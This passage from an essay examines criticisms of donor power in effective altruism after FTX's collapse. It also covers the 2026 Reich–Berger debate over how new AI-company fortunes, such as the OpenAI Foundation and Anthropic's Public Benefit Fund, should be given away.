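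The comparison with slavery overstates a donor's power, because a slave-owner can compel obedience and a donor can only withhold money. Our World in Data refused a Future Fund grant and carried on. But an organisation can safely refuse a grant only if it has other sources of funding, and a researcher in a field with two large donors may have none. So Blunt's worry depends less on how rich a donor is than on how many other donors there are. It also applies more directly to politics, where people can't avoid the effects of donations they never asked for. Robert Reich put donations by Bankman-Fried and other FTX executives before the 2022 midterms at nearly $72 million, while *What Sam Bankman-Fried's downfall means for effective altruism* gave a figure of $110 million for Bankman-Fried and his firm.

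Blunt thought longtermists were especially prone to misuse power because they focus on emergencies. Dictators often justify suspending the law by appealing to a supreme emergency, and human extinction would certainly be one. Longtermist reasoning does carry this danger, although Blunt did not show that longtermist donors had tried to suspend any laws. He was less convincing when he argued that the movement's early frugality had limited its power until arguments about effectiveness weakened it, since Bankman-Fried drove a Toyota Corolla and MacAskill had praised him for it six months before the collapse.

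Olúfẹ́mi Táíwò and Joshua Stein argued in *Is the effective altruism movement in trouble?* that the movement's problem was capture by the rich. Philanthropists can withdraw their money from any organisation that strays from their wishes, and few safeguards prevent them from dictating how it is spent. Táíwò and Stein argued that effective altruism, which might have been a safeguard because it told donors to follow evidence, instead gave billionaires a scientific-sounding reason to fund whatever already interested them. They did not cite Reich, but their criticism is close to the plutocratic weakness he saw in his own pluralism argument.

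Their main evidence was that in 2021 Open Philanthropy gave $80 million to work on risks from advanced AI and only $30 million to the Against Malaria Foundation. This compares a whole field with one charity. Inside Philanthropy noted that global health was Open Philanthropy's largest area of giving, so its donors had not abandoned the poor to fund their personal interests. A larger malaria grant would not have answered the complaint about capture either, because Moskovitz and Tuna would still have decided where the money went.

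Táíwò and Stein mentioned one direction for reform, "participatory funding", in which the people a grant affects help to control it. This is harder to arrange for longtermist work than for a village clinic, because most of the people longtermist work is meant to benefit do not exist yet. A fund could consult people alive now, since existential risks threaten them too, but they might not give future generations much weight.

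### One large donor left

The collapse made longtermist funding more concentrated, because projects that had lost FTX money now depended on whether another billionaire's staff, at Open Philanthropy, thought them worth saving. Open Philanthropy paused most new longtermist commitments on 10 November. *Some comments on recent FTX-related events*, by its co-chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, explained that if FTX money disappeared, many more projects would come to Open Philanthropy and it would have to fund a smaller share of them. A fall in the price of Meta shares had also reduced what it could spend.

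The philosopher David Thorstad discussed this dependence in a series of blog posts on billionaire philanthropy. He is an unusual critic because he accepts much of effective altruists' moral philosophy, including the idea that one should maximise expected value. In a post on donor discretion, he argued that wealthy donors shape what a movement considers worth funding, and he compared effective altruism's donors with those of the late Roman Empire and the American Gilded Age. He thought philanthropists find it hard to criticise the systems that made them rich, and tend to apply methods that worked in their own industries to fields where they may not work. Because this argument rests on history and psychology and not on Reich's view of democracy, it gives even someone who cares only about results a reason to worry about donors' power.

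Richard Yetter Chappell, a philosopher sympathetic to effective altruism, replied that critics should name the alternative policies they favour and give evidence for them, which he said they rarely do. He said they instead assume that a broadly anti-capitalist politics is correct and then look for psychological reasons why effective altruists disagree. He added that one could just as easily say a humanities professor criticises billionaires because his colleagues expect it.

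Chappell has a strong case if the dispute is about whether a particular grant was wise. Showing that a donor might be biased does not show that malaria nets or AI research are bad uses of money, and anyone who believes they are should argue that directly. One participant in the discussion, who had some sympathy for Thorstad, observed that Open Philanthropy had funded criminal justice reform when the rest of the movement had little interest in it. This counts against the claim that rich donors pull effective altruism toward conservative causes.

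But a reader called Jason answered that critics of powerful people do not normally have to prove bias, and that a serious conflict of interest is enough to justify concern. Philosophers can ignore each other's motives because anyone can check their arguments, but a grantmaker often relies on private information and only partly explains its decisions, so outsiders have more reason to ask about its interests. Jason found the argument unconvincing against Moskovitz and Tuna, and stronger against billionaires as a class. He wrote that he would be just as wary of a system in which university professors controlled most of the money.

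Chappell's demand for an alternative is also easier to meet when the question is who should decide. Blunt noted that Cremer had proposed more democracy inside effective altruist organisations, protection for whistle-blowers, and internal checks and balances. The organisations had not adopted these reforms when he wrote, he added. None of the reforms requires giving up capitalism, and protecting whistle-blowers might have brought the rumours about Bankman-Fried into the open sooner. The reforms would do less to limit donors' power, because donors could still take their money elsewhere if they disliked a more democratic organisation's decisions.

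## Reich, Coefficient Giving and the new AI fortunes, 2025 and 2026

After FTX failed, longtermists had one large donor left. By late 2026 they could hope for many more, because the leading AI companies had made their founders and employees very rich and promised large blocks of shares to good causes.

OpenAI restructured as a for-profit company in October 2025 and left a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, in control. *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (Olson, 2026) put the foundation's 26 percent stake at about $130 billion, which implies that the company was worth $500 billion. That figure is out of date. At the end of 2025, the foundation's shares and its rights to receive more came to about $167 billion (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights*, 2026). A funding round the next spring valued OpenAI at $852 billion (Bloomberg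 Law, *OpenAI Valued at $852 Billion After Mega $122 Billion Round*, 2026). At that valuation, a 26 percent stake would be worth about $220 billion, or less if the new investors' shares diluted it.

Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November 2026. ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026) valued the company at roughly $1.75 trillion at the end of its first trading day. Bhuiyan's *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation* (2026) gave a lower figure, probably because the two articles counted different sets of shares. A month before the listing, the company had announced the Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, which would start with 5 percent of its shares if stockholders approved. That is about $88 billion at the higher valuation and $65 billion at the lower. The seven co-founders have also pledged to give away 80 percent of their equity. Anthropic says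 the fund and earlier pledges together commit roughly 20 percent of its shares, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Leaves Governance Open in 5% Share Fund Plan Ahead of IPO* (2026). That is about $350 billion at the higher valuation.

Much of this money may go to causes unrelated to the far future. The OpenAI Foundation's first large commitment includes curing diseases, and Anthropic gave the disruption of work by AI as an example of what its fund might address. But Olson noted that Anthropic's founders and some of its employees have close ties to effective altruism, so longtermist projects will probably receive a share.

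Reich discussed the coming AI money with Alexander Berger, the chief executive of Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), on 9 July 2026. The magazine Asterisk hosted the debate and published an edited transcript, *What should we do about all this AI money?* Coefficient Giving helps fund Asterisk, which disclosed this and said it keeps full editorial control. The transcript includes Reich's criticisms of Coefficient Giving.

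### Expression and power

Berger and Reich had been arguing about this for about 15 years. Berger came to philanthropy after meeting Peter Singer in college and asking what he owed to other people. He then worked at GiveWell, advising donors who gave hundreds or thousands of dollars a year, and he sees large-scale philanthropy as broadly continuous with their giving. In his view, a billionaire is also trying to bring about their idea of a good world, and people in a free society do not normally have to justify that to the public. Berger said that Reich's view of the state could seem "almost imperial, as though everything requires public justification".

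Reich accepted this as a description of why people give, but denied that it entitles a donor to tax subsidies, legal protection, a perpetual institution and limited accountability. In his example, Bill Gates watches a documentary about a social studies curriculum on his treadmill, likes it, and launches a pilot in American schools. Reich said that he too has ideas about education reform when he exercises, but not the money to act on them.

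Berger, who heads one of America's largest grantmakers, shares much of Reich's complaint about tax. He said that the charitable deduction and the tax treatment of appreciated shares have "plutocratic biases", and that the subsidy for a donor in the top bracket can approach two dollars for every dollar the donor gives up. Their remaining disagreement is mostly about power.

Berger is right that donors' motives may be the same at any scale, but the effects of their giving are not. A $500 gift to a school might buy books that a teacher wanted, while $500 million can change what a whole district teaches. Berger's position therefore suits grants that leave other people's institutions alone, such as those for laboratory research. Donors owe the public more justification the closer they come to changing the rules that others live under.

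Reich gave a similar warning when the moderator, Clara Collier, asked why he had praised Jennifer Pahlka, who wants the new donors to fund government reform. He said that donors run a growing risk of acting as plutocrats as they do more to shape government policy or strengthen the state's ability to carry it out. But he thought such work could be legitimate if it repairs public institutions instead of building a parallel system, and if a legislature or the public has the final say. In his view, the donor should act as a humble petitioner.

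This is hard to apply, because the discovery argument requires somebody to persuade the government to adopt what a foundation has tested. A donor might pay for a trial, then for a think tank to promote the results, then for a campaign to pass a bill. It isn't obvious when the petitioner becomes a plutocrat, and Reich did not offer a test. The danger is greater with AI policy, since donors who hold shares in AI companies would be paying to influence the laws that govern those companies.

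### People who cannot vote

Reich's pluralism argument covers goods that only a minority of citizens want. Berger extended it to beneficiaries whom American politics would neglect even if it worked perfectly. People who need a malaria vaccine do not vote in American elections, cannot ask a representative to change what the National Institutes of Health study, and have too little money to interest drug companies. Farm animals cannot vote either, and people who would move to a city if it allowed more housing cannot vote for its council. Coefficient Giving has historically been the largest funder of campaigns to build more housing.

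Reich conceded part of this. He said most of his framework was "not immediately portable" to global giving, since there is no global state, let alone a democratic one. But he still thought lasting solutions need a capable government in the country concerned, and he called humanitarian philanthropy "a worthy Band-Aid". That description fits bed nets better than vaccine development, because nets wear out and a vaccine only has to be invented once.

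The housing case is weaker than the vaccine case. Would-be residents can usually vote somewhere, and many presumably live in the same state as the city they want to move to. Those who do can vote for the state legislators a donor asks to override local zoning, but not in a city council race that a donor funds.

Berger did not mention future people. Extending his argument to them is an inference, but a natural one, since they could be the largest group of non-voters. Schmidt and Barrett (2023), in *Longtermist Political Philosophy*, observe that future people cannot speak up for themselves in politics or markets. They cite an estimate of 10,000 future people for every person now alive, if humanity stays on Earth, but advise treating such numbers with great caution.

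It is harder to say whether a democracy wrongs these people by leaving them out. Schmidt and Barrett discuss two common principles for deciding who belongs in a democracy, one including everybody whose interests a decision affects and the other everybody whom a decision binds. There are objections to applying either principle to future people, although both seem at first to cover them. Large policies change who will be born by changing when people meet and have children. If different people would have lived in 2200 under another policy, it is difficult to say that the actual policy made anyone then alive worse off. Philosophers call this the non-identity problem. The political theorist Ludvig Beckman adds that present governments do not rule future people, who can repeal today's laws.

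Beckman's argument fails if future people cannot undo what was done, as under a dictatorship that used AI to make itself permanent. Extinction is a stranger case because it would leave nobody bound or harmed by the decision. The future people a donor hopes to help will exist only if humanity survives. That may be an excellent reason to prevent extinction, but preventing it is not much like giving the vote to an excluded group.

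Even if future people deserve a representative, that doesn't entitle a billionaire to act as one. Parents in Malawi can tell a charity that its bed nets are no use, or not hang them up, but people born in 2200 cannot correct a donor who has misjudged what they need. One longtermist might want to speed up AI so that future people inherit its benefits, while another might want to slow it down so that there are future people at all, and neither can ask them. Berger's argument therefore gives donors a reason to fund research that voters and markets neglect, but much less authority to settle disputed policy for future people.

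Schmidt and Barrett consider whether experts should make such decisions, since it is so hard to know what will help in the long run. They point out that the same difficulty could instead favor relying on a large and varied group, if experts are scarcely better at this than anyone else. That would also count against relying on a few donors. They mention the argument that almost every theory of democracy must give way when the stakes are high enough. A longtermist could use this to dismiss nearly any democratic objection, since the stakes of extinction are always high. But the only systematic attempt they knew of to measure how well governments pursue long-run goals found a strong positive correlation with democracy. This doesn't prove that democracy is the cause, but it gives even someone who cares only about the future a reason not to bypass voters.

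They also cite Reich among those who worry that longtermist philanthropy is undemocratic. In a footnote, they suggest that this worry may apply less to public institutions designed for the long term than to philanthropists who bypass the democratic process. Donors could act on this suggestion by paying to develop and test an office that represents future generations, and leaving legislators to decide whether to create it.

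### Experiments and guesswork

Longtermist donors could also meet Reich's discovery standard without claiming to represent anybody. They would have to fund experiments too slow for politicians and companies, and the patience this takes should come easily to them. They would then have to learn from the results, which is more difficult, and offer the successes to the public.

Reich criticised donors who demand measurable results within a year, because they give up a foundation's ability to take long, risky bets. But he also thought current effective altruism, including Coefficient Giving but not GiveWell, may have strayed too far from effectiveness. He said applying econometrics to what might happen 50 generations from now involves a lot of "hand-waving", and that bets about events 300 years away are largely guesswork.

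Both criticisms can be right, because how long a benefit takes to arrive is different from how long a donor must wait to learn something. Nobody alive will find out whether a scheme to improve society in 2326 has worked, so no government can adopt it on evidence that it works. Researchers can find out within months whether a test catches an AI model deceiving its users, or whether better air filters reduce infections in schools. That work could be worth funding for the sake of people alive now, and if it helped prevent a catastrophe, its benefits might last for centuries. Schmidt and Barrett, writing from the longtermist side, likewise think the most plausible way to affect the distant future is through near-term effects that persist.

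Donors still have to guess when they decide how much to spend on such projects and how much on malaria. The largest estimates of the value of preventing extinction depend on the assumption that the danger will fall to a very low level if humanity survives the next century or so. If the risk of extinction instead stayed at 1 percent a year, humanity could expect to last only about another hundred years, and preventing one disaster would be worth much less. Reich's remark is therefore a stronger objection to moving money from bed nets to AI for the sake of the trillions of people who might one day live than to the AI research itself.

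Even work on near-term risks can leave donors unsure whether they have achieved anything. Suppose that the chance of a catastrophic pandemic is 1 percent a year and a programme halves it. The chance of getting through ten years without one rises from about 90 percent to 95 percent, so a decade without such a pandemic is almost no evidence that the programme worked. Donors have to rely on smaller results, such as the effect of those filters on ordinary colds.

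Coefficient Giving's method makes it even harder for outsiders to judge a donor. Berger described "hits-based giving", modelled on venture capital, in which perhaps 1 percent of the bets produce the value of the whole portfolio. If a donor makes 100 independent bets, each with a 1 percent chance of success, there is a 37 percent chance that none succeeds, however good the donor's judgement was. Berger said that his organisation looks for hits and examines them as a journalist would. But a grantmaker that mainly studies its hits could miss lessons from its failures, and Reich's argument depends on the public being able to learn from both. Coefficient Giving also funds GiveWell's top charities, where feedback is much better, and Berger praised GiveWell for using household health surveys to check the effect of bed nets.

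Public adoption is easier to imagine for pandemics than for AI. Governments already buy vaccines and monitor disease, so they could take over a successful project. AI companies might be the only ones to adopt a new AI safety test, in which case the public would have had no say. A legislature could make the test compulsory, but it should ask whether the people who funded the test also own shares in the companies that have to pass it.

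### Where the money sits

Reich's complaints apply differently to the legal vehicles that may hold the new money. Anthropic announced its company-owned fund three months after the debate, so applying his complaints to it is again an inference.

| | Private foundation | Donor-advised fund | Anthropic's fund |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax subsidy | When the donor gives | When the donor gives | None for setting shares aside; possibly when it gives to charities |
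| Required payout | About 5 percent a year | None | None |
| Who decides | A board the donor can choose | The donor recommends, the sponsoring charity approves | Anthropic, which owns the fund |
| Public reporting | Annual tax form | Sponsors publish totals, not each account | No charity tax form |

Reich called donor-advised funds "a scandal" and said that wealth advisers were marketing them to newly rich Anthropic employees. The sponsor of a fund earns fees on the money it holds, so it has a reason to keep the money invested. Berger replied that these funds pay out about 20 percent a year on average, far more than private foundations typically do. Reich accepted that the reported average was 15 to 20 percent and that other tax rules were worse. But sponsors do not publish figures for each account, so a 20 percent average could mean that half the money is paid out at 40 percent a year and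 the other half is never paid out. Young employees with demanding jobs and no giving strategy seem quite likely to leave their money in the fund.

Reich's complaint about subsidies largely does not apply to Anthropic's fund, since the company is setting aside its own shares. The fund does worse on openness, because when Anthropic announced the plan, it had not disclosed who would oversee the fund or whom the fund would support. *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) explains that Anthropic chose a wholly owned limited liability company over a charity so that it could switch between forms of giving. Reich had complained in 2018 about other donors who used such companies.

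The fund also would not answer to the people it affects. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* points out that under ordinary corporate law only stockholders can elect, remove or sue directors, which pushes directors to put stockholders' financial interests first. The trust is meant to counteract this. Before the listing, it elected four of Anthropic's seven directors (loops, 2026, *Anthropic's corporate structure*), but its trustees choose their own successors. Anthropic has promised not to use the fund's shares for lobbying or political giving. This is a real restriction, because the law would allow such a company to do both, but the promise would not obviously stop the fund from paying for policy research.

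Berger said that the OpenAI Foundation was technically still a public charity, and he expected it to become a private foundation eventually. A 5 percent payout on $167 billion would be more than $8 billion a year. The foundation gave about $41 million in 2025, and in the eight months to December 2026 it approved $1 billion in grants and paid out several hundred million, according to IT之家's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026), a Chinese summary of New York Times reporting. The article also ranks the foundation as the largest American charity by assets. The foundation has an excuse, since most of its wealth is in shares of a company that is not yet publicly traded, but that excuse will weaken if OpenAI lists its shares in 2027, as it plans to.

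The foundation can also appoint OpenAI's board, so it oversees the company whose success makes it rich. Orson Aguilar, who leads a coalition of nonprofits watching OpenAI, asked in the Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* whether the OpenAI Foundation was a true foundation or "just a drawer on Sam Altman's desk". Altman is OpenAI's chief executive.

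### Reich's advice to AI donors

Reich asked donors to treat his personal advice with some skepticism, because he usually writes about policy. Most of the advice was about how quickly to give. Berger thought that the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's donors might together hold $400 billion at July's valuations. He called spending 10 percent of that a year, or $40 billion, a reasonable but very uncertain guess. That would be like adding five Gates Foundations. Reich observed that wealthy people have tended to give only 1 or 1.5 percent a year, which would be at most $6 billion of the $400 billion.

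But he also thought that AI donors had an unusual reason to hurry. If they believe that AI will bring abundance within 10 or 20 years, their money should do more good now than afterwards, when fewer problems may require funding. This is compatible with his praise for foundations' long time horizons, because a donor can fund an experiment that runs for decades without first holding the money for decades.

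Reich told donors who must use a donor-advised fund to commit to paying out 10 or 20 percent a year. He advised them not to start a family foundation unless they would staff it with experts. He said Silicon Valley donors want to be effective, spend their money within their lifetimes and avoid hiring a large staff, but can usually manage only two of the three. His solution was to give through organisations that pool donors' money, and he named Coefficient Giving, which by then had about 180 employees. He had seen its beginnings while serving on GiveWell's board.

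For donors unsure what to do, he suggested GiveDirectly, a charity that sends cash to poor people, or anything else GiveWell recommends. Giving cash is consistent with his old complaint about technocrats, since the recipients decide how to spend it. He also proposed saving American journalism and founding universities, though Collier doubted the case for new universities because the number of new students is falling.

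His support for Coefficient Giving is harder to reconcile with his own theory. The pluralism argument depends on many donors making different choices, and pooling their money leaves more of those choices to one staff. Reich was advising individuals on how to give well, not saying how a democracy should distribute power, but donors who took his advice would still affect that distribution. Berger did not expect the problem to become severe. Coefficient Giving had been about a tenth the size of the Gates Foundation the year before, and he thought new donors would defer to organisations like his on well under half of their money. The OpenAI Foundation held roughly half of the total, and he said it would not defer to them at all.
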